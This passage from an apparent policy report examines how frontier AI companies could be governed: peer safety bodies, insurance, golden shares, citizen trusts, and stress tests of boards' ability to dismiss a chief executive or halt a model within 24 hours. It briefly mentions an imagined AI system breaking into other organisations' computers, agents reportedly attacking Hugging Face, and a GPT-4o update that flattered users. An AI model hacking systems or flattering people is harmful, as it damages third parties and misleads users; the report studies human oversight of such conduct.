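Nuclear companies submitted to INPO partly because they knew one accident could ruin them all. Rees called his book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies also share a reputation that a single catastrophe could destroy.

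That may be true of a catastrophe, but smaller failures can help competitors. Customers who distrust one chatbot can switch to another the same day, which households unhappy with Philadelphia Electric could not easily do in 1987. Engineers from rival AI developers would have a motive to grade each other harshly and a chance to learn each other's methods. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Oil & Gas Journal raised similar worries about copying INPO in the oil industry, and also noted that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law.

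The lack of a regulator matters more. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a company that received a bad report from an AI peer body would not have to wait for permission to restart. *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, from World Nuclear News, reports that a presidential commission on the oil spill also thought INPO worked because strong government regulation backed it.

Insurance might supply some of the pressure. NEIL, the mutual insurer for US nuclear plants, requires its members to join INPO, the industry's safety body. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, possibly through a mutual insurer of their own. If a developer needed this insurance to operate, the insurer could raise its premium or refuse to renew after a bad inspection. But the insurer would have to price disasters that have never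 happened, and a company worth a trillion dollars might simply pay the higher premium.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body. It would follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July. In mid-September the companies had not yet agreed on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

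FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them and bar them from the industry. Its power comes from the law, which requires brokers to join, so expulsion ends a career or a business. A voluntary AI authority could only expel a company, which could then keep operating. Legal backing could make the authority more like INPO and the NRC combined, but smaller companies might find it hard to trust. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

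### Changing who owns or elects

A more radical approach is to give the public, the staff or several governments a place in the company's formal structure. The table is based on a simple version of each design.

| Design | Who could dismiss the head | Who could reverse the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Public golden share | The company's board | The board, or whoever elects it, unless the government vetoes the reappointment |
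| Trust governed by citizens chosen by lot | The directors whom the trust elects | Those directors, or new ones whom the trust puts in their place |
| Employee-elected directors | The whole board | The same board, if a few votes change or shareholders replace their own directors |
| Publicly owned laboratory | A minister or a public board | The same minister, or the next government |
| International consortium | A council of member governments | The same council |

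A golden share is a single share that gives a government a veto over certain decisions. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and can use it to block steps such as moving the headquarters abroad. At an AGI developer, a golden share could let the government delay a release, or stop the board from reinstating a dismissed chief executive before an inquiry had finished. OpenAI's directors might have held out for longer in 2023 if they had been legally unable to reinstate Sam Altman.

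A president could use the veto to reward a friend or keep out a critic. A time limit, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk but not remove it, because a 60-day delay at the right moment could decide a leadership fight.

A citizen trust would resemble Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, except that a lottery would choose the trustees. Ireland has used a similar method to pick members of the public for assemblies on subjects such as abortion, balancing the group by age, sex and region. The chief executive could not influence who became a trustee, and the trustees would not owe their seats to anyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends democratic oversight of AI decisions as one way to spread control without releasing dangerous models to everyone, though it doesn't propose this design.

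Citizens' assemblies normally hear experts over several months and then give advice, while trustees in a corporate crisis might have only a weekend to decide. They would depend heavily on their staff and lawyers, who could become the real decision-makers. They would also be easy targets for a public campaign like the one against Market Basket's directors. A sensible compromise would be for citizens to elect experienced directors for fixed terms and leave any dismissal to those directors.

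Employee-elected directors have a much longer record. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. A dismissal first needs a two-thirds vote. If the vote falls short, a mediation committee has up to a month to propose a solution. After that, a simple majority is enough, and the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. The employee-elected directors can delay a dismissal but can't block it if the shareholders' directors are united.

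At OpenAI in 2023, directors elected by the staff could have told the rest of the board how employees would react to Altman's firing. They might also have warned Altman. More seriously, such directors would feel the same financial pressure as other employees with shares. A company could reserve these seats for people without shares, or let only its safety researchers vote, but then the directors would be worse at predicting a revolt across the whole staff.

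A publicly owned laboratory has no investors or share price to protect. Its head would be easy to dismiss and hard to reinstate against the government's wishes. Staff could still leave for private companies, which would probably pay them far more. A minister could also remove a cautious head, perhaps because a rival country is ahead.

An international consortium would make that harder for any one politician. Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, tied votes to each member's investment, so the United States had the most votes. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote. Its council appoints the director-general, and can dismiss them, by a two-thirds majority of all member states.

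CERN's rule makes a dismissal hard to pass and hard to reverse. In a consortium of 24 countries, 16 would have to vote for it. Reinstatement would also take 16 votes, so if the other eight countries had opposed the dismissal, eight of the 16 that supported it would have to change their votes.

Governments would need years to negotiate such a body; Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect only in 1973. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies, alongside an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. To the objection that software is too easy to hide, it replies that frontier development needs enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which inspectors can find. Such an inspectorate could report on a company but not replace its head.

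A private company could adopt CERN's voting rule much sooner. Its charter could require two-thirds of the directors to approve reinstating any chief executive the board had dismissed in the past year. Opponents of a dismissal would then have to win over several directors instead of one, although they could still try to replace the board. The rule would also make a mistaken dismissal harder to reverse, so it would need an exception for cases where an independent inquiry cleared the chief executive.

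## Testing a governance structure before a crisis

A voting rule that looks sound can fail on a Saturday night because two directors don't answer their phones. A company can find such weaknesses in advance by testing its structure against an imagined crisis, and a rough test takes an afternoon. A director, an investor or a regulator could use a written test to check a claim like the one TIME reported from Anthropic's general counsel, that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic.

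### How to run the test

1. Choose one shock and give it a date and an hour. A weekend or a public holiday is best, because that is when people are hardest to reach.
2. Write down who may decide, by name, and the hour after which a decision would come too late.
3. Write down who could reverse the decision, what vote they would need, and how soon they could hold it.
4. List what each person or company involved could withhold, using the map of practical power described earlier.
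5. Mark every answer that is a guess because no available document covers the point.
6. Go through the answers in the order in which events would happen, and stop at the first step where the people with authority could not act or could not make their decision last.

The order matters because a later safeguard is no help if the process breaks down before reaching it. Suppose the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust want to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They have enough votes, but somebody has to call a meeting first. Anthropic's prospectus names his sister, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board. Bylaws usually let the chair, the chief executive or some number of directors call a special meeting. If Anthropic's bylaws limit that right to the chair and the chief executive, the four would have to wait for the next regular meeting. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director,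 according to Reuters, and many companies let the person in that role call a meeting too. The first thing to check is therefore who can call a special meeting under Anthropic's bylaws.

The test has three possible verdicts. A decision holds if those in charge can make it in time and keep it in place while the company continues to operate safely. It fails if the known facts clearly rule that out. It counts as doubtful when the result depends on a single person or on a document the tester can't read.

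A director can phone the people on the list and ask to see the contracts. An investor can demand documents before investing, but has much less leverage afterwards. Some regulators can compel answers. Anyone else has to work from public filings, which will leave most of their questions unanswered.

The answers also go out of date. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. A board should repeat the test after any change to the charter, the directors or the main supply contracts.

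### Borrowing from succession plans, banks and crisis drills

Many companies have an emergency succession plan, which names the person who takes over within hours if the chief executive dies or leaves. Such plans usually assume that a chief executive who leaves will cooperate. An AGI developer's plan should also cover one who is angry about leaving and is still talking to the staff. It would need to list who can change his access to the models, who speaks for the company, and which decisions the interim chief executive must leave to the board.

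Banks plan for something closer to a fight over resources. Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, that explain how they could fail without bringing down other firms. A bank has to identify the services it can't stop providing, the contracts and computer systems behind them, and the legal obstacles to keeping them running. Regulators can reject a plan, and in April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight big banks they reviewed. US rules also make the largest banks write a short pause into many financial contracts, so that the other side can't cancel immediately just because the bank is being wound up. An AGI developer could ask its computing suppliers for a similar pause after a change of leadership.

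In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a crisis talk through a simulated one under time pressure while an organiser feeds them news. For an AGI developer, one person could play the dismissed chief executive and another a rival with money to hire his staff. The directors should do this without the real chief executive in the room. They could hold the exercise every year and include several other shocks, so that rehearsing a dismissal doesn't alarm him by suggesting they are planning one.

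Some evidence suggests that practice of this kind helps, though none of it comes from AGI developers. The best figures are for debriefs, in which people discuss what they have just done. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. The effect was similar in simulations and real work. But a board that dismisses a chief executive once a decade has few chances to apply what it learned, and its opponents can act in ways the exercise didn't anticipate.

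Research on succession plans is closer to the subject but covers conflict less. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022) found in *CEO Succession Roulette* that US companies with a plan faced less uncertainty when the chief executive changed. They also found that a chief executive's job depended more on performance at these companies, and took this as a sign that boards were readier to replace a weak one. *Changing of the Guards*, a 2018 paper using hand-collected data on public companies, found that those with plans had fewer forced departures and fewer interim chief executives. The findings are compatible, since a board might dismiss fewer chief executives but be better at choosing which ones to dismiss. However, companies that plan may simply be better run, and an ordinary change of chief executive is much easier than one that most of the staff oppose.

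Decision-makers may not use a plan they have prepared. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023 but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Directors under pressure might likewise drop a good plan for whatever deal they are offered, so an exercise should include a tempting offer to settle.

### Four shocks at four companies

The table applies the test to OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (as the founder-controlled company) and Google DeepMind (as the subsidiary). All the verdicts are inferences from public documents and assume that every board seat is filled. A private contract could change several of them.

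In the dismissal scenario, the directors dismiss a chief executive who misled them about a safety test. At Google DeepMind, the equivalent would be Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dismissing Demis Hassabis. In the staff revolt, most employees threaten to join a rival unless the leadership reverses a decision. In the supplier's suspension, the main supplier of computing power cuts off service with a few hours' notice. In the model incident, an AI system is breaking into other organisations' computers and must be halted within 24 hours, but the head of the AI business objects.

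| Shock | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal over candour | Doubtful: the directors could do it, but a narrow majority could lose a member within days | Doubtful: the trust's directors have exactly enough votes | Fails: Elon Musk's own votes decide | Holds: Pichai can replace Hassabis and Google can keep the laboratory running |
| Most staff threaten to leave | Fails: the threat worked in 2023, and the directors have gained no hold over staff | Doubtful: much depends on whether the founders back the decision | Doubtful: Musk can refuse but could lose the researchers | Doubtful: Google can send in other engineers, but perhaps too few who know the models |
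| Main computing supplier suspends service | Doubtful: it has other suppliers, but their spare capacity is unknown | Doubtful: it has more than one supplier, but the contracts are private | Holds: it runs its own data centres | Holds: its owner is its supplier |
| Model incident needs a halt within 24 hours | Doubtful: staff can pause the model, but the safety committee's clearest power is over releases | Doubtful: the board can order a halt if all four of the trust's directors are reachable and agree | Fails: nobody can overrule Musk | Holds: Pichai can overrule Hassabis |

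Google DeepMind does best, mainly because Pichai can clearly act. It would do much worse if he himself objected to the halt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. It also reported that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had no defined authority for safety decisions and no oversight body.

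With a 24-hour deadline, ordinary absences become a governance problem. If each director independently has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, all four of the trust's directors at Anthropic would be reachable only 66% of the time. If one of them were missing and everyone else attended, the vote could split three to three.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee would be easier to gather, if it has the power to order a halt. In October 2026 its members were two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of a committee to attend, so both would be needed, and the committee could meet 81% of the time. OpenAI's safety committee, if it has five members, needs three of them and would have that many 99% of the time. Anthropic could easily close most of this gap, because Delaware law lets a board name alternates for absent committee members.

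### What one vacant seat changes

In the most favourable version of the model incident at Anthropic, all four of the trust's directors are available and vote for a halt. They win four to three, and the halt holds. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, as it was in October 2026, and nothing else changes, the vote is three to three, the motion fails, and the model keeps running.

The vacancy does less harm if Anthropic's staff have already paused the model and only the board can restart it. The board then votes on whether to restart, and a tie leaves the model paused. The result also depends on whether the chief executive can still break ties, as he could before the share offering. The next table assumes that he wants the model to run and that no conflict-of-interest rule stops him from voting.

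| With one trust seat vacant | A tied motion fails | The chief executive breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs until the board halts it | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| The model stays paused until the board restarts it | Stays paused | Restarts |

A company that wants tied votes resolved in favor of caution therefore has to require a board vote before restarting a model that staff have paused, and bar casting votes on safety decisions. These rules are useful even when every board seat is filled, because a director could resign or fall ill on the day of an incident.

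### What published ratings measure

An investor may want to look up a company's grade instead of examining its governance directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

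In a survey question about emergencies, the institute also asked the companies whether they had tested rolling a model back worldwide within 12 hours, tested restricting its abilities, held a live drill in the past year, written a response plan with a named commander, and arranged 24-hour contacts with government.

| Company | Overall score | Governance grade | Answer on emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
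| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | "Other", with links to its policies |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | "Other", with a description |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | None shown |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | None shown |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Claimed every item |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Did not return the survey |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Did not return the survey |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Did not return the survey |

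Z.ai, a Chinese developer, failed on governance but was the only company that said it had run a live drill and made all the other preparations. OpenAI wrote that it could roll back models globally and had done so in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The company described its response plans and on-call staff but did not mention a drill. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, so Z.ai may be well prepared or may only have been willing to tick boxes.

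The governance grade is narrower than its name suggests, because three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. These matter for a dismissal over candour, because directors need someone to tell them the truth. The fourth covers the company's legal structure. If the experts weighted all four equally, legal structure would make up about 4% of the overall score, but they were free to choose their own weights, so the true figure is unknown.

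The evidence on structure was also thin. The experts' sheet described Meta as a "for-profit company" and left out that Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Anthropic's entry came from the 2025 edition, so it did not record that one of the trust's directors had left in May 2026. OpenAI's entry covered the nonprofit's control but not how many directors sit on both boards. None of the three entries included who could dismiss the chief executive or how long the dismissal would last.

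The Index's comments are more useful than its grades. Its reviewers recommended that OpenAI stop letting executives override the Safety Advisory Group, and they noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. Both points are directly relevant to a 24-hour halt. The reviewers also criticised the largest developers for weakening earlier promises to pause, which suggests that a written commitment might no longer be in force when someone needs it.

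Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to endorse the call and still have an excellent plan for emergencies.

The evidence in the July edition stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Other ratings have limits too. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which need not cover a fight between a board and a chief executive. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, was last updated in September 2025, a month before OpenAI's restructuring. A high grade in any of these is modest evidence that a company takes safety seriously, but it doesn't predict who would be in charge after an internal crisis.

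### Documents that outsiders cannot see

Many of the verdicts are "doubtful" because the relevant documents aren't public. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". Anthropic's share offering should help, since a US company going public has to file its charter, bylaws and many important contracts with its prospectus. Those filings are a good place to start when testing Anthropic's governance, because they may now include some documents that were private in early October.

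| Document | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust agreement, unpublished on 7 October 2026 | How the trustees vote, what happens if they tie, and who can end the trust |
| Anthropic's voting agreement, unpublished on the same date | Whether the trust has promised to choose directors in a certain way |
| Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, also unpublished then | Whether any investor could veto a decision, and whether that right ended with the share offering |
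| The Founder LLC agreement | Whether a dismissed founder keeps his vote |
| The OpenAI Foundation's current bylaws | How many directors must agree, and whether Sam Altman may vote on his own dismissal |
| The full contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft | What Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology during a dispute |
| Computing contracts at every developer | When a supplier may suspend service, and how much notice it must give |
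| Staff share agreements | What employees lose by leaving, and whether a change of leadership alters it |
| The private trusts that hold Musk's and Zuckerberg's shares | Who votes if the founder is incapacitated, and who decides that he is |
| Google's internal rules on halting a model | Who can stop a deployment if Pichai and Hassabis both object |
| Emergency succession plans and the results of drills | Whether anyone has practised |

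Anthropic's voting agreement is easy to overlook, but loops inferred from the charter that the trust had signed it, and suggested that it might bind the trust's choice of directors. If so, the trust's majority on the board might be less independent than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out a similar problem with the trust agreement, which could leave the trustees without much practical power even if its drafters meant well.

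Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. Supply contracts contain prices, and a dismissed chief executive could use a published emergency plan to see which people to call first. But a company could answer a few yes-or-no questions without publishing the documents, and pay an outside law firm to confirm the answers. It could say whether any supplier can suspend service because the chief executive has changed, whether the chief executive can vote on his own dismissal, and whether someone else can halt a model immediately and has ever tried. An investor who asks before buying shares has a fair chance of getting an answer.
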